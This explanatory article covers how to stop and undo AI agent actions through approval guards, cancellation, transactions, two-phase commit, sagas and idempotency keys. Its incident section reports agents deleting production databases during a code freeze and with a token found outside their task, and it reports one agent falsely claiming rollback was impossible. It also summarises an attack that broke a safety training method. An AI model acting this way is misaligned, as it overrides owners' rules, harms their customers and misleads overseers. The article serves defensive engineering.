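# Stopping an AI agent's action when a risk or compliance threshold is crossed

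## What it means to abort an agent's action

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses other software to carry out a task, for example by looking up records, editing files, sending messages or paying bills. Each request it makes to outside software is a tool call, and any change the call makes outside the agent is an effect. Companies that run agents usually want a way to stop them when an action looks too risky or would break a rule. Stopping a program that only produces text is easy, but stopping an agent is harder because switching it off doesn't undo its effects, some of which may be half finished. Aborting an action, in the sense database engineers gave the word, means cancelling it so completely that none of its effects remain.

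### How an agent acts

The language model at the centre of an agent can't directly access a database or a bank account. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the usual loop. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one accepts. The model responds with a structured request naming a tool and its inputs. The application reads the request, runs the operation and sends back the result. The model then either makes another request or finishes.

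Ordinary code runs between the model's request and the actual operation. A developer can put a guard there, a check that the action must pass before the software carries it out, and the guard works whether or not the model behaves well. The developer can't always add one, though. For some tools, such as web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, and the developer's application normally sees it only after it has finished.

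Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects a client program on the agent's side to a server program on the tool's side. The protocol's section on tool calls, *Tools* (2026), recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a call and that the client show the user the inputs before sending them. The protocol's team (2026) has observed that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxes (closed-off environments) instead.

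### One payment, three chances to stop it

Suppose a company's agent handles supplier bills. It reads an invoice for $4,800, marks it as paid in the company's ledger, and then generates a call to a payment tool, which will send a payment order to the company's bank. A separate program gives the payment a risk score, which estimates how likely or how harmful a bad outcome is. The company has set a threshold at which the system intervenes. At some point in this process, the score crosses the threshold, perhaps because a slow lookup shows that the supplier's account number changed yesterday.

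If an action is aborted before the tool call is sent, the application doesn't run the call. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a version of this for the company's agent-building toolkit. When a tool needs approval, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, and the application can save the whole state and resume once someone has approved or rejected the call.

According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, checks on the user's input run in parallel with the agent by default. This saves time, but the agent may already have run tools when a check fails. A developer who wants the check to finish first must turn off parallel mode. Checks attached to individual tools run before each call, but only for tools that the developer has defined as functions; the built-in shell tool, for example, bypasses them. OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool that creates the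 effect. For cybersecurity work, it also recommends that the system fail closed, refusing the action if the reviewer times out or is unavailable.

Once an agent has sent a call, aborting it means asking another system to stop, and that system may not comply. Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a client can cancel a call in progress, and the server should then stop work. But the server may ignore the cancellation if it has already finished or if the request can't be cancelled, and network delay can make the cancellation arrive too late. In the protocol's Ruby toolkit, according to Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* guide, nothing forcibly ends tool code that is already running, so the tool has to keep checking for a cancellation and exit by itself. A server should send no response to a cancelled request, and a client should ignore any response that arrives late. For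 a payment, that late response might have been the only confirmation that the money had moved.

Cancelling the tool call is also different from cancelling the payment order, which may already be with the bank. Under New York's commercial code, in New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, a cancellation is effective if it gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act before the bank accepts the order. After acceptance, it works only if the bank agrees or a rule of the funds-transfer system allows it. Once the supplier's own bank has accepted, the original order must also have been unauthorised, or the sender must have mistakenly paid twice, paid the wrong party or paid too much. A high risk score is not one of these grounds, and although a suspicion that proves correct may well fit one, somebody has to establish that first. By default, the sender owes the bank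 its expenses for the attempt even if it fails.

When an agent's payment is interrupted, often nobody knows whether it went through. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that after a timeout, the action may have failed, may have succeeded, or may still be on its way. The agent's own software can't guarantee that it will cancel a request a remote service has accepted, unless that service provides a way to do so. Looking up the payment doesn't settle the question, because a missing record may appear a minute later. Sending the request again risks paying twice, unless the service accepts an idempotency key, a unique label that lets it detect and ignore a repeat.

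Zhu and colleagues tested how well agents recover from such states in 58 simulated cases. Agents that received only a prompt to gather evidence reached a certified safe completion in 9 cases. Agents that also received advice from a planning program reached it in 30. The other 28 ended without a certificate, even though the planner had a complete list of the ways each service might behave, which real operators rarely have.

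The last possibility is that the payment has already settled when the score crosses the threshold. It is then too late to stop the payment, and the only option is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, which covers the seller's side of card and similar payments, cancelling before completion is free, while a refund afterwards may incur a fee and Stripe keeps its original processing fees.

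At each of these moments the ledger still shows the invoice as paid, so even stopping the agent before it sends the call leaves the company's books wrong.

### Transactions, and effects that don't fit them

Databases have a standard answer to the ledger problem, and *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sets out the vocabulary. A transaction is a group of operations that belong together, here the ledger entry, the payment and perhaps an email telling the supplier to expect the money. Either all the operations take effect and the transaction commits, or it aborts and none of its effects survive. This property makes the transaction atomic. Once it commits, only a further, compensating transaction can alter its effects. In Gray's example, an employer who has underpaid a worker corrects the error with a second payment.

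Gray built this machinery mainly to survive crashes, but some transactions will have to abort even on perfect hardware, because of a typing error, insufficient funds or an operator who changes their mind. Since the means of undoing a transaction already exist, a programmer can abort with no extra work whenever the data looks bad. Aborting an agent's work because of a risk score works the same way, except that the score triggers the abort.

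Aborting a transaction works as long as the system controls everything the transaction changes. Gray set apart what he called real actions, which can't be undone once they have happened. His examples were cash dispensers and airplane wings. Virginia Tech lecture slides on *The Transaction Concept* give the standard treatment, which is to defer the action until the transaction commits. An effect that the system has prepared but holds back in this way is a staged effect.

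Card payments already support staging. Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* explains how a seller can reserve money on a customer's card and collect it later, typically within 7 days for an online purchase. If the seller never collects, the hold lapses and the money becomes available again. Stripe's *Payment capture strategies* recommends using the interval for fraud checks, which leaves time for a slow risk score to finish. But bank debits through the American ACH network don't support holds. And with Afterpay, an instalment service, the "hold" takes the customer's first instalment and refunds it if the seller doesn't collect, so part of the payment takes effect before commit.

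*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies an agent's actions by how far their effects can be undone. Some actions, like reading a file, change nothing. Some can be reversed exactly, as when the agent deletes a file it created. Some can only be compensated for, as when it cancels a booked ticket and pays the fee. The rest are irreversible, such as settling a financial transaction or deleting unique data without a backup. Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensating. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows that a better model won't remove this cost. Better tools might, for instance a payment service with a proper cancel function.

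Sources differ on which actions count as irreversible. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. But the recipient may already have read the original, so it makes more sense to call the email irreversible and the correction a partial repair. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions as irreversible, which is too coarse because a card hold can be released before the payment is taken. It seems better to ask separately whether the system can hold back a tool's effect and whether anything can remove that effect afterwards. The system can hold an email in an outbox indefinitely, but the email's effect is hard to remove once it is sent.

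Software has no reliable way to learn automatically whether a refund exists or whether an action's effect can wait. The Model Context Protocol lets a server label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or connected to the outside world, but none of those labels covers either question. They are also only hints, and a malicious server can label a tool read-only and delete files with it. Research hasn't filled the gap yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found that only 27 of 435 works exposed any rollback mechanism. A transaction that spans several services with separate records also needs a protocol for cancelling across them, such as two-phase commit or a saga.

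### Circuit breakers

A second tradition of stopping comes from engineers who run large websites, and it solves a different problem. When a service hangs, its callers pile up waiting and the failure spreads. Michael Nygard's book *Release It* popularised a remedy called the circuit breaker. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, illustrates it with working code.

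The breaker is a wrapper around a call. It is normally closed, which means it passes every call through and counts failures. (The terms come from electricity, where a closed circuit is one that carries current.) In the article's example, five timeouts in a row open the breaker, and one success resets the count to zero. While the breaker is open, it returns an error for every call immediately, without sending anything. After a waiting period, it becomes half-open and lets a trial call through. If the trial succeeds, the breaker closes again, and if it fails, the wait starts over. The article also suggests tripping at a 50% failure rate, or tolerating ten timeouts but only three failed connections. The version in Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* trips on the number of failures within a given period. For an agent, the wrapper could also count denied actions or add up risk scores.

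A breaker only affects later calls. Say the bill-paying agent has ten invoices to pay, and the first five payment calls time out. The breaker opens and blocks the other five, but it does nothing about the first five and has no record of what they changed. A payment can go through even if its call times out, so all five may have been completed. An atomic abort would have to find out what happened to each payment and undo whatever had taken effect.

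Two other features of the pattern fit payments badly. The half-open trial is a real call, so testing whether it is safe to resume means making a payment. A breaker that opens at the wrong moment may also block a payment after the agent has written the ledger entry, leaving the kind of partly completed work that transactions exist to prevent. These are not flaws in the original design, which was meant to spare a struggling server, but they mean that a system with a breaker and no way to undo completed steps can stop an agent without aborting its action.

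In AI research, "circuit breaker" also has an unrelated meaning. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, used it for a training method that disrupts harmful output inside the model. The training pushes the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word) on harmful text away from those of the original model, until the two point in unrelated directions. It keeps the activations on harmless text close to the original. A model that starts a harmful answer then tends to become incoherent or refuse. On 100 requests for harmful tool calls, the method cut compliance by more than 80%, even when the test forced the model to begin its answer with a tool's name. A month later, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reported a 100% success rate against these models after making a few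 simple changes to an attack that directly manipulates the numerical form of the input. The attack requires access to the model's internals, and Schwinn acknowledged that the result might not carry over to more ordinary threats, but it did undercut the strongest robustness claims. The method is now mostly of historical interest for stopping agents, because it makes a model less likely to request a harmful action but cannot stop a call that has already been sent.

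### Scores, rules and errors

A hard compliance rule blocks an action whenever a fixed condition applies, without needing a risk score and however harmless the action otherwise looks. The Model Context Protocol team gives the example of a rule against using destructive tools without approval. A threshold on a risk score is softer, since it turns an estimate into a yes or no. It can govern a whole transaction as well as a single call. *POLAR* (2026) describes such a threshold in STRATUS, an agent system for repairing faults in cloud services, where a single severity number determines whether a group of repair steps commits or aborts. A separate undo agent keeps a stack of the executed steps so that it can reverse them.

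Any such test makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless action that the system stops, and a false negative is a harmful action that it lets through. Here are some invented counts for 10,000 payment orders:

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the system stops, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that get through, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. Of the 288 payments that the system stopped, 198 were harmless, which is more than two thirds. This happens when harmful actions are rare, so a false-positive rate means little without the number of harmless actions. Partnership on AI warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm the people who handle the alerts, and a reviewer who finds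 that two out of three alerts are false will probably start approving actions without checking them.

Lowering the threshold stops more harmful payments but also more harmless ones, so where to set it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For example, as an alternative to their training method, Zou and colleagues had a small classifier read the internal activations of Mistral-7B, an open model, and halt the output once its score passed a threshold. Refusals on ordinary conversations rose from 2.0% to 3.6%, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over five test settings, fell from 80.6% to 14.3%, though the attackers didn't know the classifier was there.

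The harm from a false positive also depends on when the system stops the action. If it wrongly holds the $4,800 payment before the agent sends the call, the supplier waits a day for the money. If it wrongly tries to reverse the payment after settlement, the company may owe the bank its expenses, and if the reversal succeeds, the company has to pay the supplier again.

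## Coding agents that deleted production databases

Coding agents write software and run commands for developers, including commands that change databases. Developers usually keep a development or staging version of a system for experiments, separate from the production version that customers use. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database. In April 2026, an agent running in the code editor Cursor deleted another, apparently along with its backups. In both cases, the owner had given the agent written rules against this kind of action, but no software blocked the command.

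### Replit, July 2025

Replit's customers describe an app in ordinary language and an agent builds it, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, had spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app this way. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. According to Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*, the agent's file of standing instructions included the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

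Replit apps then used one database for both testing and live data, and the agent's working environment already contained the connection details, so the agent didn't need to find a credential. During the freeze, some of its queries came back empty, and it ran a command called `npm run db:push`. The command wiped records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. In *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, Tianzhou (2026) puts the time at 4:26 a.m. and describes the command as a wrapper around the database's instructions for dropping and creating tables. Tianzhou's company, Bytebase, sells protection against such accidents.

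When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage at 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent also claimed to have destroyed months of work in seconds, although Lemkin had been building for only nine days. A language model generates explanations of its behaviour the same way it generates any other text, so the agent's claim that it panicked is weak evidence about why it ran the command.

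The agent could have done further harm by telling Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was therefore impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and reported on 19 July that it had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). The next day he posted that nobody could enforce a freeze on such a platform, and the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

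### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, posted within days of the event. On Friday 24 April, Cursor was running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. The agent hit a credential mismatch and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

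To do this, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation on the account. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request with the identifier of the volume that held the production database. Nine seconds later the volume was gone, apparently with all the backups stored on it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the same date and also describes a single call.

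When asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of these customers, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database but still had accounts with the payment company Stripe, which kept billing them.

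More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. By Monday 27 April it had recovered it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Most of the detail about the agent comes from Crane alone. But Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token had the widest possible access, and that the deletion ran immediately.

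### Would a threshold have fired?

The code freeze was the clearest signal available before the Replit agent ran its command. A freeze is a hard compliance rule, but this one existed only as text for the model to read. Replit had no software setting to indicate that a freeze was on, so no automated guard could have checked for one.

A guard could instead have limited the damage by capping how many live records one command may delete. A cap of 100, for example, would have been triggered here. Such a guard has to read the database instructions because, as Tianzhou points out, a sandbox that monitors the agent's network traffic detects only a connection to a database. The guard would also have produced many false positives. Agents building an app often rebuild tables, and as long as test and live records shared one database, the guard would have had trouble telling a routine rebuild from a disaster.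 Separating the databases makes false positives much less common, because there is rarely a good reason to drop a table in production.

There were more warning signs in the PocketOS case. The agent had a task in staging but was about to delete something in production, using a token made for managing domains. No single program had all of this information. Cursor could in principle access the task and the token's origin, but the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Railway was better placed to determine what the volume held, but it had no access to the task. According to Abdelwahab, its API treated the request like one from an automated build script. Still, a rule at Railway that held every volume deletion for confirmation would have needed only the operation's name, and no information about the agent.

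A circuit breaker wouldn't have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because a single call deleted the database on the first attempt. It might have worked better at Replit, where the agent had been making unauthorised changes during the freeze, but only if a program had recorded those changes as violations.

Once the commands were running, there was almost no chance to stop them. Nine seconds is too short for a person to notice, understand and cancel a deletion, and Railway's API offered no way to take the request back. Lemkin's first post suggests he discovered the loss only when he returned to the project. In both cases, the realistic choices were to refuse the call beforehand or repair the damage afterwards.

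### An instruction and a block

Crane describes system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, as "advisory, not enforcing". An instruction in a prompt makes a forbidden action less likely, but the model can still request it. A block is ordinary code, or a missing permission, that makes the operation fail whatever the model requests. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction. A block, such as denying the agent's database account permission to drop tables, would have made the command fail with an error message.

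Repeating an instruction doesn't enforce it, and neither does buying a better model. Lemkin's eleven warnings didn't stop his agent, and Crane stresses that PocketOS paid for the top model and wrote explicit safety rules into the project's configuration. Two incidents are too few to show how often agents ignore such rules, and a stronger model may well break them less often. But an owner who could lose the whole business in one call needs a block that works even when the agent ignores its rules.

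The agent quoted a rule against destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume at Railway isn't a git command, so the agent said it had broken a rule that, read literally, didn't cover what it had done. A block with the same wording would have let the deletion through. Denying permission to delete production data is safer than listing the commands that might delete it.

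Blocks can also fail. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which says its guardrails can stop tool calls that would destroy production environments, but doesn't explain why the guardrails didn't work in April. Crane also reports that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to limit the agent to read-only work until the user approves a plan. A user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands.

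Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the operation by text message or email. Typing the name wouldn't achieve this, since an agent that can write the request can also write the name. A text message would work as long as the agent can't read the phone, and an email would work only if the agent can't access the inbox.

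### Who held the means of undoing

*Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) describes the feature, then only two months old, that let Lemkin undo the deletion. Neon, the company that hosted the databases, recorded every change to the data and typically kept the history for up to 7 days. Each Replit checkpoint corresponded to a moment in that history. When a user rolled back, Neon created a branch of the database as it had stood at that moment, and Replit put the branch in place of the current one. Even if the agent dropped every table, the history remained in Neon's storage. The main danger was that Lemkin would believe the agent and let the 7 days run out.

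PocketOS was in a weaker position because the recent backups that Crane knew about were stored in the same volume as the data. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. One credential could therefore destroy the database and those backups. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, and a customer's token couldn't delete those. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, so it's unclear which copy Railway used. Either way, a usable copy existed all weekend, but only Railway could restore it, and PocketOS didn't know it was there.

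Zhai and colleagues class the deletion of unique data without a backup as irreversible. These cases suggest a stricter test, in which a backup makes a deletion reversible only if the credential that deletes the data can't also delete the backup and, in practice, somebody knows that the backup exists and how to restore it. Both agents wrongly said their deletions couldn't be undone, so an owner should check whether the data could be restored before giving an agent access to it.

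Even a successful restore is cruder than an abort, because rolling back to a checkpoint discards everything that came after it, while an abort leaves other work alone. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes a passage from Replit's guide at the time that describes this limitation. Lemkin lost little because the app had no paying customers yet, but in a busy rental business the same operation could erase a day of real bookings. Railway's restore on Monday also came too late to help the people who had stood at a rental counter on Saturday.

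### What the companies changed, and the argument over blame

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised separate development and production databases, easier restores and a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Masad also said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, which may explain its false claim about rollback. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

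Separating the development and production databases is the stronger measure. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can't modify the production database and reads it only through a read-only copy. When the agent changes the structure of the development database, the change becomes a staged effect that waits until the user publishes the app. Replit flags anything that might remove data, and the user has to approve the change. Some copied apps kept the old arrangement, however, and shared a database with the original app until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026.

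Separation also complicated recovery. App History had restored code and data together. For a production database, Replit's *Data recovery* now tells users to restore the data, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and then publish again. Because these steps aren't atomic, someone who does only the first may be left with an app that expects tables the database no longer has.

Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and the company extended the delay to its API and backups. An agent can still send the same request, but the owner now has two days to cancel it. The delay covers only deletions, so it wouldn't help against an agent that connects to a database and overwrites good records with bad ones. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's server for the Model Context Protocol, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent that finds an old token on disk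 can bypass that server, as this one bypassed the dashboard, so his claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and says that every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticises Railway for its all-powerful tokens and PocketOS for storing one with its code. SaaStr admits that it never imagined the preview and live versions of its app would share a database.

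The disagreement about tokens is partly about what "narrower" means. The tokens Abdelwahab lists can be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment. A token limited to staging would have stopped the agent. But Crane needed a token for managing domains, and if those domains belonged to the production system, a token limited to production might still have let the agent delete the production volume. Crane is asking for tokens limited by operation, so that a token for managing domains can't delete anything.

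## Two-phase commit and sagas: cancelling work across several services

Railway could restore PocketOS's data because it held both the disk and a spare copy. An agent that pays a bill leaves effects with several organisations, and none of them can restore what the others hold. In a version of the earlier invoice example, the agent has three steps: reserve $4,800 of budget in the company's ledger, order a bank transfer to the supplier, and email the supplier to say the money is coming. Just after the second step, a slow lookup shows that the supplier's account number changed yesterday, and the risk score crosses the threshold. To abort, the company has to cancel the reservation and the transfer and hold back the email. The systems involved keep separate records and communicate over a network that sometimes loses messages.

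### Two-phase commit, message by message

Database engineers worked out the standard protocol for this problem, two-phase commit, in the 1970s. One program, the coordinator, decides the outcome, and each service that holds part of the transaction is a participant. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, define the protocol precisely enough for software to check it. With the ledger, the bank and the mail service as participants, it would run like this:

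1. The coordinator sends each participant a "prepare" message.
2. Each participant gets ready without making anything final. The ledger writes a provisional reservation, the bank sets $4,800 aside, and the mail service puts the email in an outbox. Each one saves, on storage that survives a crash, whatever it needs to finish its part or remove it. Only then does it vote yes. A participant that can't do its part votes no.
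3. If every vote is yes, the coordinator writes "commit" in its own log and sends that decision to everyone. If a vote is no, or doesn't arrive in time, it sends "abort".
4. Each participant logs the decision, carries it out and sends an acknowledgement. The coordinator keeps its record of a commit until the last acknowledgement arrives, because a participant that crashed will need to ask about the outcome when it restarts.

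Gray and Lamport leave out the fourth step, but *The Computer System Trail* (2026) lists acknowledgements from every participant as required for commits in two common variants. In Gray and Lamport's version, the first participant votes without waiting for a request, so a commit among N participants takes 3N − 1 messages, or 8 with the three here, not counting acknowledgements.

The participants and the coordinator must write to their logs before they send anything. If the coordinator sent "commit" and crashed before logging the decision, it could restart and abort a payment that the bank had already made. If the ledger crashed after voting yes but before logging its vote, it might be unable to commit the changes it had agreed to.

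A risk check fits easily into this protocol because the coordinator may abort for any reason until it has committed. In the example, the ledger and the bank have voted yes and the mail service is still preparing when the score crosses the threshold. The coordinator sends "abort", the ledger deletes the provisional entry, the bank frees the money, and the email never leaves the outbox. The company could also make the risk check a fourth participant. The payment then couldn't commit while a slow lookup was still running, and if the risk check crashed before voting, the coordinator would time out and abort, so the system would fail closed.

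In two-phase commit, the coordinator can abort only until it writes its commit record. If a score crosses the threshold after that, it is too late to abort, because the protocol requires committed participants to stay committed.

### Participants that have voted yes

The ledger can cancel the reservation on its own before it votes. After voting yes, it has to wait, because the coordinator may already have told the bank to pay. If the coordinator's machine fails just after the third yes vote arrives, the participants have no way of knowing what it decided, as Gray and Lamport explain. Comparing their votes would not help, because three yes votes are consistent with both a commit and a last-second abort over a risk score. The budget and the cash stay frozen until the coordinator restarts and reads its log. An operator could cause this by responding to a risk alert by switching off the machine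 that runs both the agent and the coordinator.

One apparent remedy is to appoint a new coordinator. Gray and Lamport object that a classic textbook account of this never explains what a participant should do when two programs claim to be the coordinator. Another remedy, three-phase commit, adds a "pre-commit" round before the final decision. According to *The Computer System Trail*, the participants always abort if the coordinator crashes before all the pre-commit acknowledgements arrive, and always commit if it crashes afterwards. But if a network failure splits the participants into two groups, the groups can still reach opposite decisions. *The Computer System Trail* often favors ordinary two-phase commit with each participant replicated across several machines.

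Gray and Lamport's remedy, Paxos Commit, replicates the coordinator. It uses 2F + 1 coordinators and keeps working as long as F + 1 are up, so with three coordinators it can tolerate the loss of one. It sends more messages than two-phase commit, which is the special case where F is zero.

None of this helps if the bank won't take part, and a bank seems very unlikely to let a customer's software freeze its records indefinitely. Helland (2007) observed in *Life beyond Distributed Transactions* that developers of very large applications had given up on transactions across machines, except within small clusters, because they were slow and fragile. Helland, then at Amazon, had spent much of his career advocating such transactions. The paper is based on experience, not measurements, and replicated databases have since made the technique more robust within a single organisation, but the objection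 still seems right for transactions between organisations. The company can use two-phase commit for its own ledger and outbox, but it probably needs another method for the bank.

### The two generals

A well-known puzzle shows why no protocol can remove the waiting. The puzzle first appeared in 1975 in a version about gangsters, and Gray (1978) recast it with generals in *Notes on data base operating systems*.

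Two armies are camped on opposite sides of a town. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals can communicate only by sending messengers through enemy territory, where the defenders may capture them. The first general sends "attack at nine" but can't safely attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second general sends a confirmation but can't safely attack either, since the defenders might have captured that messenger. If the first general then confirms the confirmation, the first general again doesn't know whether the message arrived.

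Suppose some fixed exchange of messages was enough for the generals to coordinate, and take the shortest one that works. It has at least one message, because the generals can't coordinate without any. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender attacks either way. The receiver must then attack either way too, or one army would sometimes attack alone. The last message therefore wasn't needed, which contradicts the assumption that the exchange was the shortest, so no fixed exchange is enough.

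*Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* attributes the difficulty to the need for common knowledge. Each general must know about the attack, know that the other knows, know that the other knows this, and so on without end. The generals can't reach common knowledge through messengers who might not arrive. *Common knowledge revisited* states that under any correct protocol, neither general ever attacks.

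The company and the bank are in a similar position. No exchange of messages can guarantee that, by a given moment, both are certain whether the payment is going ahead. Two-phase commit doesn't contradict this, because it sets no deadline. Its participants never end up with opposite outcomes, but they may wait indefinitely to learn the outcome. Gray and Lamport cite a related theorem by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson. If messages can take any length of time and even one participant may fail, no deterministic protocol can guarantee both consistency and progress, except one that always aborts and so never makes a payment.

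### After a timeout

Without a shared protocol, the agent's software sends the bank a request and, if it times out, can't determine whether the transfer happened. Leach explains in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* that the caller can safely retry if the connection never opened. If the connection broke later, the caller often can't tell whether the service stopped midway or finished the work.

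Aborting is especially awkward when no one knows whether the transfer went through. If it did, the company needs to get the money back, but if it didn't, asking the supplier for a refund makes no sense, and a supplier that grants one by mistake will lose $4,800.

Idempotency keys, the unique labels that let a service recognise a repeated request, solve part of this problem. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the main version of Stripe's API stores the first response to each key and returns it for any later request with the same key, unless the parameters differ, in which case it rejects the request. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains that a caller can easily perform an action at most once, by trying only once, or at least once, by retrying until it gets a confirmation. Performing it exactly once is harder, and a key achieves this by ensuring that retries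 don't repeat the action.

Resending the request works for a caller that still wants the payment. Once the risk score has crossed the threshold, the caller needs to find out whether the payment happened, and resending is dangerous because it will make the payment if the first request never arrived. Looking the payment up is safer. When a server error leaves the outcome unclear, Stripe's *Advanced error handling* recommends retrieving the payment's record, inspecting the request in the dashboard and watching for notifications. It also advises attaching the caller's own identifier to the payment, so that the caller can match a late notification to its records.

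Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours and may then delete them, so a later request with an old key can count as new. If a payment call times out on Friday and the agent waits until Monday for a reviewer before repeating it with the same key, it may pay twice. After 24 hours, Stripe says to establish what happened before retrying. The newer version of its API has a 30-day window, but there a retry makes Stripe try to complete partly failed work, whereas an abort is meant to cancel it.

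The key must also stay the same across retries. AWS's guidance for AI agents, *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, calls this the most important detail. A new random key for each retry would not prevent duplicates. AWS recommends computing the key from the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the contents of the request. That could still fail with a language model. If the model writes "Invoice 4471" in the payment reference the first time and "Payment for invoice 4471" the second time, the keys will differ and the supplier may be paid twice. A key based on the invoice number would be safer, much as Stripe suggests using a shopping cart's identifier.

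For services that don't accept idempotency keys, AWS's *Idempotency and retries* recommends recording that a step has started before running it and turning off retries, with a card charge as the example. This guarantees that the step runs at most once, not "exactly once" as the page describes it, because the charge never happens if the software crashes after recording the start and before sending the charge.

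Even a perfect idempotency key covers only one service. The ledger, the bank and the mail service could each carry out its request exactly once and still complete a payment that the company wanted to abort.

### Sagas

Long database transactions can hold on to resources and delay the short ones queuing behind them. To reduce these delays, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed breaking a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, with other work able to run between them. The database would guarantee that either the whole sequence finished or compensating transactions ran to repair a partial execution. Engineers now use the same idea across separate services, where each service commits its own step immediately without waiting for a coordinator's decision.

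Each step T₁, T₂, T₃ has a matching compensation C₁, C₂, C₃. If the saga aborts after T₂, the full history is T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁. In the example, the ledger has committed the reservation and the bank has accepted the transfer order. When the score crosses the threshold, the agent's software tries to get the money back, then releases the budget. The email was never sent, so it needs no compensation.

Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* notes that compensations don't have to run in the exact reverse order of the original steps, and that some can run in parallel. The order matters here because if the software released the budget first, another agent could spend it while the original $4,800 was still missing.

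A compensation also can't just restore the old values. Suppose the reservation lowered the budget from $20,000 to $15,200, and someone else then reserved $3,000, leaving $12,200. Resetting the budget to $20,000 would erase the other reservation, so the compensation has to add $4,800 to the current figure, giving $17,000.

Other people can act on a saga's effects before it undoes them. While the budget stands at $15,200, a manager might turn down a $16,000 purchase that it would otherwise have covered. The compensation restores the $4,800, but the purchase stays rejected, so a saga is not fully atomic even when every compensation works. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the manager's reading of the temporary balance a dirty read, and suggests a "semantic lock", a marker showing that an update is still in progress. If the reservation had been marked "pending", the manager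 would at least have known to wait. Microsoft also mentions using sagas for low-risk updates and distributed transactions for high-risk ones, though this is possible only where the services support both.

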